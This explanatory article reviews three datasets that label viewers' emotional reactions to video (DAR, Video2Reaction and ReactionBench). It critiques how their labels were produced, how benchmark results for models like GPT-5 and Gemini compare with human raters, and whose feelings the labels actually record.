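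Film comments also have a timing problem, because a person may write days after seeing the whole film and may be responding to the ending, an actor's death or a childhood memory. "This scene still breaks my heart" could describe a wedding that is joyful to anyone who doesn't know what happens next. A model that receives only the wedding lacks the information that explains the sadness.

Video models did badly on *Video2Reaction* without training on it. After training, the best top-3 F1 was 77%. This measure combines the share of predicted emotions that are correct with the share of correct emotions that were predicted. If the predicted and correct lists each have three emotions, 77% means about 2.3 match on average. As with DAR, the trained models could have learned how audiences react, how the models used to read the comments tend to label emotions, or both.

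### Reactions that other people can see

Zhao and colleagues define a reaction by what a viewer does. On their scale, 0 is calm viewing with no visible or audible reaction; 1 is a slight smile or nod; 2 is an audible laugh or exclamation, or raised brows with a forward lean; and 3 is a scream, a jump, hands to the face or recoiling. Raters compare each moment with the same viewer's behaviour in the rest of the recording. A viewer who sits in silent dread correctly scores 0 under this definition.

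The recordings come from online creators who film themselves watching games, films, music and other material. Gemini 3.6 Flash picked out moments with strong reactions, and eight people scored 3,257 of them on a four-point scale with written definitions, with at least three scores per moment. Agreement was modest for such a scale. Two raters gave the same score 57% of the time, compared with about 45% if they had drawn scores at random from the overall pool.

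Gemini's scores aren't part of the answer key, but the selection still favours reactions that a Gemini model detects. The 250 videos in the intensity test also show only seven creators, and 200 of the videos come from Patreon, where fans pay creators for their work. These creators have even more reason to perform than the people whose faces supplied labels in the earlier reaction-video datasets.

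The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, models score the intensity of several moments in one recording. In the second, they receive a reaction and four excerpts from the video the person was watching, and pick the excerpt that was on screen at the time. The correct answer comes from the timing of the recording, so nobody has to judge it, although a viewer may still be laughing at something from a few seconds earlier.

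The third task is to explain what caused the reaction. For the reference answers, three annotators watched 200 moments and completed most of the work, each writing one sentence without seeing a model's suggestion. Using human answers avoids scoring a model against text from a related model, but these explanations too were written afterward by people other than the one reacting. When a man was startled by a dinosaur in a trailer, one annotator wrote of "fearfulness" and another wrote that he was "amazed", but nobody asked the man, who alone could say which was closer.

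### Models against one more rater

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models. The table shows how five of them did at matching and at ordering pairs of moments by intensity. To compare models with people on ordering, the researchers set aside one rater at a time and scored both that rater and the model against the average of the other raters.

| | Matching | Ordering, all moments at once | Ordering, one moment at a time |
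|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 51.6% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50.0% | 58.5% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 44.6% | 58.3% | 66.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.5% | 54.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.9% | 51.8% | 62.5% |
| One human rater | not measured | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 50% |

When models scored one moment at a time, most did slightly better than a human rater, but the difference in scales favored the models. Raters had four possible scores, and in 56% of cases the rater gave every moment in the video the same score. Such ties earn half credit, the same as guessing. Models scored from 0 to 100, so they could separate two moments that a rater had to call equal. When the researchers kept only cases in which the rater had distinguished between moments, the rater was right 77.2% of the time, and Gemini, which scored all the moments at once, was right 59.7% of the time.

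The models also received only one still per second, without sound, whereas on this scale a laugh counts partly because raters can hear it. Gemini's matching score rose to 54.5% when it received the full video with sound, but with 112 questions a gain of that size could easily be due to chance.

The matching scores are more troubling because GPT-5 may not have used the reaction at all. In a follow-up with 109 of the questions, it scored 42.2% with the correct reaction, 37.6% with no reaction and 38.5% with a different reaction from the same creator. These differences are within the margin of error. The score with no reaction is well above chance, so GPT-5 could evidently guess which excerpt would provoke a strong reaction. Its explanations scored 2.69 out of 5 with the correct reaction and 2.75 with one from another clip.

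The follow-up also included a rerun of GPT-5 on all 112 questions, and its score fell from 50.9% to 42.9%. Small differences between models in the matching column therefore mean little. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and a stronger model may use the reaction better. Zhao and colleagues don't report how well people do at matching, so it's unclear how much models could improve. Some reactions may fit two of the four excerpts equally well.

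### Whose feeling the labels record

| Dataset | What people supplied | What AI models supplied | Whose response it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAR | Emotions for the whole clip | Times, choice of emotion for each segment, reasons | An imagined typical viewer's |
| *Video2Reaction* | Social-media responses | The emotion in each response | The people who wrote, as a model reads them |
| ReactionBench | Scores for behaviour, explanations | Choice of moments | One creator's behaviour, as observers see it |

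DAR's timelines are a model's estimates of the emotion most of the audience would feel at each moment, which Dellandréa and colleagues call the expected emotion. Comments can express what particular people felt, but not what the rest of the audience felt. Zhao and colleagues state that their benchmark is not for inferring private mental states. Even a model that scored 100% on it could not determine whether a scream came from fear or from a wish to entertain subscribers.

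None of the three datasets includes a direct comparison of its labels with viewers' own reports of the same moments. Zhao and colleagues' overview of earlier datasets lists "reported emotion" as the human response behind DAR. People did report the three candidate emotions, but nobody reported feeling them at the times DAR gives.

Researchers could make the comparison for DAR's method using the existing second-by-second ratings of Koide-Majima and colleagues' 550 clips. They could have the DAR models annotate those clips and check whether reported fear rises where a segment begins with "fear". For comments, they would have to recruit an audience, ask everyone what they felt, and then see who posted and what they wrote. The creators in ReactionBench would be the easiest to ask because there are so few of them.
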